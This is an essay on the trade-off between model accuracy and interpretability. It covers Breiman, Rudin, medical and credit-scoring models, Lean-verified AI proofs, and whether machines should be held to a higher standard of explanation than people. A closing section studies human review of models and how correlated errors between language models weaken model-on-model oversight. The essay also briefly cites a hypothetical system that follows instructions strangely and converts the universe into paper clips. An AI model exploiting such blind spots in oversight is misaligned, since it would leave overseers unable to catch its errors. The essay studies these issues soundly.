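Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. *Data modellers*, whom he put at 98 per cent of the profession, assume a formula for how nature produces the data. They might assume that a professor's salary is a weighted sum of her sex and 25 facts about her academic record, plus random noise, and then treat the weight on sex as a measure of discrimination. *Algorithmic modellers* treat the workings of nature as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases well. Breiman sided with the algorithmic modellers. He complained that data modellers drew conclusions about their formula rather than about nature, so a badly fitting formula could mislead them.

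He also valued readable models. He once used a *decision tree*, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts. One question was whether a case came from a certain district. After he showed the tree to the state's judges, one of them remarked that he had known the people in that district were dragging their feet.

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His preferred method, the *random forest*, builds perhaps 100 trees, each with some random choices, and combines their votes. It predicted better, but he gave it an F for interpretability because nobody can follow 100 trees at once.

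| Task | Errors, single tree | Errors, forest |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Identifying types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Diagnosing breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Predicting diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman concluded from results like these that simple models are generally not the most accurate, and he called this conflict the Occam dilemma. But the forest's advantage over the tree varied widely across his datasets. The forest made about a quarter as many errors as the tree on the letters data, but almost as many on the diabetes data.

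Noam Chomsky objected to algorithmic modelling for a different reason. At a 2011 MIT symposium, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about the growing use of statistical learning in studying language. According to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky replied that the field had adopted a new notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". He said that someone who filmed enough swarming bees could predict the next swarm better than any bee scientist, but that bee scientists wouldn't care because prediction isn't their aim.

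He accepted that statistics could help when researchers combined them with known properties of language. One way to find where words begin and end in speech is to look for points where the next sound is hard to predict. In English, this method mostly finds syllables rather than words, but it works much better with the added rule that each word has one main stress.

The best-known reply is *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* by Peter Norvig, a computer scientist then at Google. Norvig argued that Chomsky was really objecting to Breiman's algorithmic modellers. He agreed that engineering success doesn't prove a theory right, but he counted it as evidence. He also pointed out that Newton's law of gravitation is a statistical model too, because it contains a constant that physicists estimated from imprecise experiments. Chomsky's complaint therefore applies only to models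 with huge numbers of fitted values.

Norvig also showed that adding an exception to a rule can make it less accurate. In a trillion words of English text, the rule "I before E" gives the right order 79 per cent of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75 per cent, because words such as "science" and "society" are so common.

In Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, the linguist Mark Liberman found two claims in Chomsky's remarks. The first is that science should explain and not merely predict, and Liberman largely agreed. The second is that scientists should prefer contrived experiments to observing things in their natural state. Bees are a poor example for the second claim. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for research on how bees communicate, began studying their way of life because a scientist had concluded from laboratory experiments that they were colour-blind.

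### Explaining language and explaining a decision

As an argument, Chomsky's objection runs:

1. Science aims to explain, which means finding the principles behind what people observe.
2. A model can predict observations well without containing those principles.
3. Statistical models of language only predict, unless researchers build in known properties of language.
4. So the success of these models does not explain language.

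The second premise is sound, as the filmed bees illustrate. Norvig disputes the first because science also gathers facts, which theories have to fit. The third has weakened most since 2011. Chomsky had argued in the 1950s that a model predicting each word from a fixed number of earlier ones must fail on a sentence such as "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment". With enough copies of "ever", "she" is no longer among the words the model uses, so it can't choose between "fiddle" and "fiddles". Norvig accepted this criticism of those early models but not of statistical models in general. Current language models handle such sentences easily, although nobody gave them rules of grammar.

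Linguists still disagree about language models because using grammar correctly is different from explaining it. Steven Piantadosi claimed in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach. In *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, Hao (2025) replied to a paper that took this as a sign of crisis and called for more rigour. Hao attributed the crisis to the limited social ambitions of linguists in Chomsky's tradition.

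Whoever is right, the dispute is about whether a model explains language, whereas a rejected loan applicant wants to know why the model rejected the application. A model can show its reasons without explaining the behaviour it predicts. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of models that use past crimes to predict future ones. A defendant could check every point on such a one-page scorecard, but past crimes don't cause future crimes, so the scorecard wouldn't explain why people reoffend. Likewise, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, which explains that answer but not how people add. Chomsky's objection therefore supports neither claim 3 nor claim 4.

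### Defining the cost

Let F be all the models a bank could use, and let R be the ones a person can read. If A(f) is the accuracy of model f on future cases, the cost of interpretability is

cost = (highest A(f) for f in F) − (highest A(f) for f in R).

Choosing only among readable models can't improve on the best accuracy in F, the full set of models, because every readable model is also in F. It loses no accuracy if some readable model does as well as the best model in F. The definition alone doesn't determine whether such a model exists for a given task.

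Suppose a lender's customers earn pounds or euros and borrow pounds or euros, with all four combinations equally common. They repay exactly when the two currencies match. A scorecard that adds points for each fact and approves everyone above a threshold can't represent this, because earning euros must move the score in the same direction whichever currency the customer borrows. At best, it is right about three of the four combinations, or 75 per cent of customers. The rule "approve if the currencies match" is always right. Requiring a readable model lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points if only scorecards count as readable, and not at all if short rules count too.

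Rudin thinks that Breiman saw a general conflict between accuracy and interpretability partly because he had a narrow idea of simplicity. He compared complex methods with straight-line formulas and trees, whereas she would count as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

Chance also reduces the accuracy lost by using the scorecard instead of the matching rule. Suppose that illness, windfalls or other chance events lead 30 per cent of customers in every combination to do the opposite of what the matching rule predicts. The rule is then right 70 per cent of the time, and no model can do better. The scorecard is right about 70 per cent of customers in three combinations and 30 per cent in the fourth, which averages 60 per cent. The loss falls from 25 points to 10, and would be zero if outcomes were pure chance.

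The definition compares the best possible models, but experiments can compare only models that somebody has found. Breiman's single trees came from CART, a procedure he had helped develop by 1984, which chooses questions by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best whole tree. Rudin objects that Breiman's results show the limits of CART, not of trees, and says that computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Her criticism is fair, but a better search is unlikely to make a small tree competitive at reading handwritten digits.

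When training data is limited, a large model may learn chance patterns in it, so a readable model may predict better in practice, even though the accuracy lost by requiring readability, as defined, is never below zero.

Readability also depends on how a model is written. Norvig's example is the number of handshakes when every Supreme Court justice shakes hands with every other. For n justices, the answer is n × (n − 1) / 2. A table listing the answer for each n from 0 to 9 is just as accurate over that range, but the formula shows where the numbers come from and still works if Congress adds a tenth justice.

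### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Breiman also described what he called the *Rashomon effect*, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. Very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The *Rashomon set* contains all of these models:

Rashomon set = every f in F with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε,

where ε is a small margin, such as one percentage point.

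There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a formula. Breiman gave three such formulas whose errors were within 1 per cent of one another, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. He argued that data modellers can't claim to have found nature's formula if very different ones fit equally well.

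Rudin uses the same effect to argue that the Occam dilemma usually disappears. Her argument, which she developed with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, has three steps:

1. When outcomes are noisy, many models are nearly as good as the best one, and small changes to a good model usually produce another good model.
2. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, as a smooth curve can follow a slightly wavy one.
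3. If the set of good models is large enough, it therefore includes a simple function that lies close to a complicated one.

Noise also helps indirectly by making complex models more likely to learn chance patterns in the data, which pushes analysts towards simpler kinds of model. A larger share of these simpler models perform about equally well.

The argument depends mainly on step 2, because having many good models isn't enough. The networks that classified electrocardiograms, for example, were all accurate and differed from one another, yet none was readable. As Rudin herself states, a Rashomon set contains a readable model only if some readable model closely approximates a good one. This condition is plausible when the inputs are age, income and missed payments, and much less so when they are pixels.

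The Rashomon effect also has both advantages and disadvantages for applicants. Two equally accurate scorecards may rate the same person differently. The reasons for each rating would be clear, but neither scorecard would show why the bank had chosen it over the other.

### Tables of records

Some of the earliest evidence against the dilemma came from credit scoring. In a commentary on Breiman's article, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported that every model using between 27 and 36 facts about a customer performed equally well on new cases. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built for the same data. Breiman dismissed this as an exception.

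Rudin had a similar experience starting in 2007, when she began helping to predict fires and explosions under New York's manholes. Her data included dispatchers' typed notes and records of electrical cables going back to the 1880s. No complex method did better than *logistic regression*, which computes a weighted sum and uses an S-shaped function to turn it into a probability. The power company's engineers could also read the simple model and point out faults in the data, which eventually made the predictions more accurate.

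Hoadley and Rudin both built readable models for a living, so broader comparisons are more convincing. Many of these test *additive models*, which give each input its own curve and add up the results. A reader can inspect every curve and see, for example, that the estimated risk falls with age and then levels off. Additive models are usually compared with *boosted trees*, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

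In 2019, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft compared their additive model with boosted trees and logistic regression at predicting from census records who had a high income. The chance that a model would rank a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner was 0.928 for the additive model, 0.927 for boosted trees and 0.907 for logistic regression. In 2024, Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model and seven other common methods on 20 tables of data, with 68,500 training runs in all, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

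Rudin's further claim that complex neural networks can't make progress on many noisy problems now looks too strong. In 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues described a transformer, trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, that outperformed boosted trees on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. So the best model for a small table may well be one that nobody can interpret. Rudin is usually still right that an interpretable model loses little accuracy, though even a small loss may matter to a lender with millions of customers.

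The best-known warning about opaque models comes from a project to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk and could be treated at home. According to Nautilus, neural networks were right more often than the other methods. But another method had produced rules that people could read, and one of them implied that pneumonia patients with asthma should go home. These patients did have fewer complications in the hospital's records, because the hospital's policy was to send them to intensive care. Following the rule would have denied them the care that kept them from getting worse. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could have found it by reading their weights.

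Later work on similar data is evidence against the trade-off, though people often cite this case as an example of it. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, with extra terms for some pairs of inputs, on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. The chance that it would assign a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for random forests and boosted trees and 0.84 for logistic regression. The model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but doctors could see that term and remove it.

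Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they could read the model and already knew that asthma is dangerous. They might have accepted an equally false pattern about something less familiar. Removing the asthma term would probably make the model look slightly less accurate on records from the same hospital, even though it would be safer to use. A comparison based only on past records can therefore overstate how much the hospital loses by choosing a model that doctors can correct.

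Some organisations give up accuracy for a model they can understand. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules. The company chose the rules because its staff could relate to them, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. At about the same time, an American defence research agency presented a chart that ranked methods, with the more accurate ones shown as harder to interpret. Such a chart leaves out the kind of data being used, which largely determines whether the ranking is right.

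### Images and text

Rudin agrees that very complex neural networks dominate image and language processing. She says this is because the answers there aren't noisy. A picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, so a complex model can come close to perfect accuracy, and noise doesn't erase its advantage over a simple one. In the currency example, the scorecard likewise lost the most accuracy when customers always followed the rule.

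The lack of noise can't be the whole explanation. Predicting from a chest X-ray whether someone will be alive in ten years is extremely noisy, but a scorecard of pixels would still be useless. Each column in a loan file records something people had already named and measured, such as debts, but the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing alone, so a short formula based on pixels has no useful facts to combine.

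Some researchers try to make the networks themselves easier to read. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all the weights forced to zero, so that each unit was connected to only a few others. For a given simple task, they then removed every part the model didn't need. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The remaining mechanism was small enough to draw. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text.

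Across the tasks tested, the mechanisms in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In a model of fixed size, forcing more weights to zero made the mechanisms simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models made it possible to have both simpler mechanisms and better predictions.

To achieve that improvement, the sparse models needed between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They were also hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the leading language models are far larger. The result shows that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability isn't fixed for text, but nobody has yet built a readable model that could replace a leading one.

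### Whether symbolic methods are still needed

Decisions based on tables of records can be explained without anyone writing rules by hand. A computer can fit a scorecard or an additive model to the data, and a person can check the reasons for each result. Defenders of symbolic AI can use claim 4 to argue that programs with explicit rules are still necessary, because the best predictors are opaque and people are owed reasons, but this doesn't follow for tables of records.

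People may want reasons for how a system classifies images, but rules for recognising a face are still hard to write. The case is stronger for *hybrid systems*, in which a network handles the part nobody can write rules for and a symbolic program or readable formula does the rest. Gary Marcus holds a similar position.

One kind of hybrid inserts a readable step before the decision. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained a network to estimate medical findings, such as bone spurs, from knee X-rays, and a second model to grade arthritis from those findings alone. Together, the two models were about as accurate as an ordinary network. A doctor who disagrees with a finding can correct it and see how the grade changes. But the step from pixels to "bone spur" is as opaque as before, so the explanation covers only the last part of the decision.

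In another kind of hybrid, a network proposes answers and a symbolic program tests them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, used a language model to suggest extra lines and points for a geometry problem, and a program with explicit rules worked out what followed from them. LeGris and colleagues divided the work in the same way when they fitted programs to people's wrong answers on grid puzzles. The network doesn't need to be interpretable, because the symbolic program rejects its mistakes.

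### Answers that people can check

Some answers are easy to check even if they were hard to find. If a neural network factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing anything about the network. The multiplication doesn't show how the network found the factors, or whether it could factor another number.

Linear programming means finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with its staff and materials. The possible plans form a many-sided shape called a polyhedron, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. Theorists usually describe the *simplex method* as moving along the edges from corner to corner until it finds a best plan.

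Warren Hirsch asked in the 1950s whether a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions always has a path of at most n − d edges between any two corners. For a cube, which has six faces in three dimensions, the limit is three edges, and opposite corners are exactly that far apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. That left open the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, which allows longer paths as long as their length grows no faster than some fixed polynomial in n and d. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried and failed to settle it.

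On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts wrote that she hadn't looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a certificate from Lean. Lean is a program that checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier steps or from the axioms. The check is the same whether a person, a neural network or a random search wrote the proof.

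Checking a proof is stronger than testing on examples, because a valid proof covers every case that its theorem describes. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to design a circuit that distinguished two musical tones almost perfectly. As Nautilus recounts, the circuit relied on faint electrical interference between neighbouring components, and it failed when he copied it to another batch of hardware or when the temperature changed, which his tests had not covered.

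People can also use a checked result before they understand its proof. Huiberts concludes from the disproof that no simplex method that visits only exact corners can always be fast. She thinks this matters little in practice, partly because the smallest polyhedron in the proof has an enormous number of dimensions, and partly because real software uses tricks that the theory leaves out. Huiberts and her colleagues had already shown that one of these tricks, changing the constraints slightly before starting, makes the simplex method reliably fast. The disproof now implies that this trick is a real improvement.

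Formal proof checking still requires some trust, because someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Results without formal proofs lack this protection. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of its results without formal proofs "could have issues". Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority.

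The larger gap is in understanding. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checkers within a day. But no person has read the whole proof, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

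Each line of the proof follows explicit rules that a patient reader could check, but the proof as a whole is impossible to understand, like the loan program with a million interlocking rules. Using a symbolic method therefore does not guarantee that people will get reasons they can understand.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that something people can't share, follow and learn from shouldn't be called a proof. That seems to conflate proving a result with explaining it. The Lean code establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but so far it has given people little insight into why.

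Insight into the proof may come later. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge himself expects most of the code to be unnecessary. Terence Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs and finding the right one. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's main mathematical library, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that formalising mathematics helps people understand it better. But people don't automatically get that benefit when a model does the formalising.

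Few decisions about people can be checked this way. No certificate can prove that an applicant won't repay a loan. The bank can find out only by lending her the money, so it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

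## Whether machines should explain themselves when people often cannot

A bank can't prove that an applicant it refused would have defaulted, so the applicant has to judge the refusal by the bank's reasons or its record. A loan officer's reasons may be confabulated, yet banks relied on loan officers for generations. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to demand better explanations from a machine. They are right that a bank shouldn't have to publish every step of a network's calculation. But the explanation a decision-maker owes depends on what other grounds people have for trusting it, so it can be fair to demand a better explanation from one decision-maker than from another that is equally opaque.

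### The parity argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, give an influential version of the argument. Its steps are roughly:

1. Society relies on experts who can't fully explain their judgements.
2. Learned systems are no more opaque than those experts.
3. Decision-makers that are equally opaque, and decide equally important matters, should meet the same standard of explanation.
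4. So it is a double standard to demand more of learned systems than of experts.

People often cannot fully explain their decisions, even when they are required to give reasons. Judges must give reasons, but much of what they decide is almost impossible to challenge. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, because the trial judge saw the witness in person. A judge can say that an offender's age counted heavily in the sentence, but not how her mind arrived at that weight.

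For step 2, Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by how a system's parts work and explaining it by what the system believes and wants. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, her friends need no further explanation, and an account of her neurons would only get in the way. Zerilli and colleagues think learned systems can already offer something equivalent. For example, an insurer can tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night.

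They support a legal right to explanations of this kind, and object only to demands for much more. In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. If a full explanation means an account of the process that produced the decision, no judge or doctor could give one either.

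Medicine offers some of the best examples for the argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Treatments with a convincing explanation have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. If trials matter more than theories, a diagnostic network that passes trials seems to deserve as much trust as a drug that does.

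Some authors suggest that putting interpretability before accuracy in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against this charge. The charge assumes that interpretable models are less accurate, which is often untrue for tables of patient records but usually true for scans. Blackman's review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves and improve the combined accuracy of doctor and system.

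People seem to hold machines to a higher standard. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. That may explain why the double standard feels natural, but there could still be good reasons for it.

### Whether learned systems are as opaque as people

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, rejects step 2 because giving a reason affects how people act afterwards. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience in effect commits herself to that reason. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues may object. She therefore tends to make later decisions fit her stated reason, even if something else influenced the first one.

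Choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made, gives some support to the idea that people's explanations influence their later choices. In follow-up experiments, people who had explained why they preferred a face they had actually rejected tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. After-the-fact explanations of a model don't change its later decisions. If a method like LIME attributes a prisoner's risk score to his age when the model actually used his ethnicity, the model will keep using ethnicity until a programmer notices.

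This difference helps future applicants more than the one who received a false reason. It is also unclear how closely people keep to their reasons. Peters argues that they must do so fairly well, since accusations of inconsistency are rare. But an applicant who sees only her own file cannot tell whether an officer treated someone else differently.

There is direct evidence that experts are inconsistent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that people who judge the same case twice often reach different conclusions. In one study it describes, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because a formula applies the same weights every time. A bank can get the same consistency,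 and make its stated reasons binding, by using a scorecard that contains only those reasons.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, have a different objection to step 2. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures and relies on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅,

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. No ordinary belief corresponds to this quantity, so nobody can complete the sentence "it thought there was a dog because...". They call such a system a *proper black box*. A second program might supply an explanation in everyday words, but nobody could check whether that explanation was faithful to a reason that has no everyday equivalent. This is a good objection for images. It is weaker for loan files, whose inputs already have names, and where the bank can rerun the network with a smaller debt.

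Another common reply is that one can question a person. An applicant could ask a loan officer whether a guarantor would have helped, but the officer would answer from a theory about her own behaviour, which might be wrong. If the model takes guarantors into account, the bank can add one to the application and rerun it. The officer's real advantage is that she can consider facts the model has no input for. If the applicant shows that a missed payment was the bank's own mistake, the officer can disregard it. With the model, someone has to correct the file and run it again, so the applicant needs a person with the authority to do that.

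### Whether equal opacity calls for equal standards

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and learned systems are equally opaque, but rejects step 3. People can't see into a judge's mind, but they have long experience of how human minds behave. Hill calls human opacity stable, uniform and relatively safe, while learned systems are diverse and change quickly. In his extreme example, a system follows its instructions in a strange way and turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do. He also expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas a learned system might find new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them.

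The evidence on shared errors supports part of Hill's argument. In most image tests, people's errors resembled other people's more than they resembled models'. But networks often make errors similar to those of other networks, so they are less diverse than Hill suggests. People are also less uniform than Hill suggests, since some pairs share few errors. The argument works best as a claim about particular systems and tasks. A system whose errors are unfamiliar to the people relying on it needs closer inspection, and researchers can measure how unfamiliar those errors are.

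Günther and Kasirzadeh also reject step 3, because people are responsible for the machines they design. In 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Software that adjusted the plane's angle relied on a single sensor, and it pushed the nose down when that sensor gave a false reading. To prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the design depended on one sensor, which they couldn't learn from being told that the software "believed" the nose was too high.

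Engineers can inspect and change an algorithm much more easily than a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for what algorithms do, and should normally hold algorithms to a higher standard than humans. They add that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy, which limits how closely anyone may examine them.

The point also applies to learned systems, although the flight software wasn't one. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health software by examining the target its designers had chosen. Different people also need different explanations. A crash investigator needs to know about the design, but a loan applicant usually needs to know what counted against her.

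Another objection is that one model can repeat the same mistake millions of times. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country, and they think higher stakes call for more transparency from both people and machines. They therefore concede much of the objection, because a bank's model is in effect a rule for every applicant and so deserves more scrutiny than one loan officer. Unlike someone bound by a supreme court's ruling, an applicant refused by one prejudiced officer can try another bank, but if all the banks use the same model, she will get the same answer everywhere.

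Zerilli and colleagues are less convincing about responsibility. They argue that people need the threat of dismissal or disgrace because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines don't have such motives. But the company that uses the machine does have them, such as the desire to save money by skipping tests.

An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, proposes holding public agencies that use AI to the standard that already applies to human decisions. They would still have to give applicants the usual reasons in ordinary language, and would remain fully responsible for the decision. This keeps someone answerable without a special rule for machines. It works only if officials can find out whether the reasons are true. Otherwise they may write a plausible justification for an output they don't understand.

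### When unexplained judgement deserves trust

Some unexplained expert judgements deserve much more trust than others, and the parity argument leaves out this difference. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied how experts use it well. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

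Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the cues. Some cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses' judgement deserved trust before anyone could explain it, but once it was explained, other hospitals could teach the cues to new nurses.

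Long-term political forecasts don't meet the first condition. In a many-year study, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because such events are too complex to predict. An expert's confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is skilled, because unskilled intuitions can feel just as certain.

Feedback can also mislead people. In the early twentieth century, one doctor was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. Kahneman and Klein use the term *wicked environment* for a setting like this, in which experience makes wrong intuitions look right.

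Loan decisions are also a poor setting for intuition. Few borrowers default, and the cues are weak, so an officer has little chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein recommend algorithms for this task because algorithms combine weak cues consistently. They also cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat experts in 63, did about as well in 65, and did worse in 8. A model that is no more opaque than a loan officer may therefore deserve more trust than the officer, because of its record rather than their equal opacity.

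Both conditions also apply to learned systems. A network can't learn reliable cues if none exist, and its training data serves as its feedback. That feedback may measure the wrong thing, as medical costs did in the health software. It may be missing, as it is for applicants a bank refuses. It may also be distorted by earlier decisions, as in the pneumonia records, where the hospital's own treatment made asthma look protective.

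Even a well-trained system can stop meeting the conditions when its environment changes. Suppose the loan network receives an application from someone who has worked at the same factory for twenty years, spends half his income on debts and has missed no payments. The network estimates his chance of repayment at 99.6 per cent. If the factory's owners then announce that it will close, the estimate does not change, because the network learned that a long job history means security, which is no longer true for this applicant.

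A loan officer who had heard the news would reconsider the application. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an unusual situation as a sign of genuine expertise. Engineers can build an alarm that compares new applications with the training files, but this application would not trigger it, because the figures are the same and only their meaning has changed. The bank might not discover the problem until borrowers began to default, perhaps a year or more later. Kahneman and Klein therefore want algorithms used only where conditions are unlikely to change enough to make them obsolete, and want people to keep monitoring them.

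The same problem limits the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a diagnostic network may become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats different patients. A successful trial of a network is therefore weaker evidence about its use elsewhere than a successful drug trial is.

A system's decisions need less explanation when it has a good recent record on similar cases, measured by the right outcome. When the record is old or misleading, an explanation can reveal faults that the accuracy figures don't show, such as a learned rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

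### What shared errors do to human review

Many organisations have a person check a model's decisions. Whether this works depends partly on how often the reviewer and the model are wrong about the same cases. If the reviewer answers a yes-or-no question without seeing the model's answer, an error goes unnoticed when both are wrong, because their answers match.

If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent of cases. With error consistency κ, the share becomes

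share wrong and unnoticed = 0.10² + κ × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.01 + 0.09κ.

At κ = 0.5, the reviewer would notice only 45 of the model's 100 errors in 1,000 cases, instead of 90 at κ = 0, so 5.5 per cent of cases would be wrong and unnoticed. In the first image tests, κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and a standard network. With those values, 4.0 per cent of cases would be wrong and unnoticed when one person checked another, and 1.6 per cent when a person checked the network.

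Human-like errors are harder to catch because the reviewer tends to make them too. But they are easier to anticipate, which helps when a reviewer has time to check only some of the cases. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases look difficult to people, and the reviewer makes 80 of her 100 errors on those. One model also makes 80 of its 100 errors on the difficult cases. Another makes 100 errors spread evenly across all the cases, so only 20 are on the difficult ones. Suppose also that, among cases of similar difficulty, the models' errors are independent of the reviewer's.

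| What the reviewer checks | Errors noticed, human-like model | Errors noticed, unfamiliar model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | about 68 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Only the 200 that look difficult | 48 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

For the unfamiliar model, checking every case works better than checking only the difficult ones, because most of its errors are on cases that the reviewer finds easy. A hospital that asks for a second opinion only on doubtful scans will miss the errors a network makes on obvious ones. It could reduce the problem by also checking some scans at random.

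These figures assume that the reviewer forms her own opinion first. Kahneman and Klein warn of *automation bias*, people's tendency to become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. If the reviewer accepts the model's answer in a random half of cases and judges the rest independently, κ is again 0.5 and the share of unnoticed errors is again 5.5 per cent. Careless review can therefore undo the advantage of a model whose errors are unfamiliar.

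If their errors are independent, the model and the reviewer disagree in 18 per cent of cases, and each is right in half of those cases. Someone still has to find out which one is right, and a faithful explanation could help by giving that person something to check.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A company could save the reviewer's time by having a second language model check the first. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, but accurate models seem to make many of the same ones.

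*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often when both were wrong. Accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often than inaccurate ones, even after the study accounted for company and design.

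Comparing models with random guessing makes their shared mistakes look more significant than they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The answer keys may also contain errors. If two models correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, the test counts this as a shared mistake. These cases make up a larger share of apparent errors as models improve, so they could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes.

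Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. They compared only models from different developers, and the more capable ones were more alike. Their measure adapts error consistency by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and including the probability a model gives each answer.

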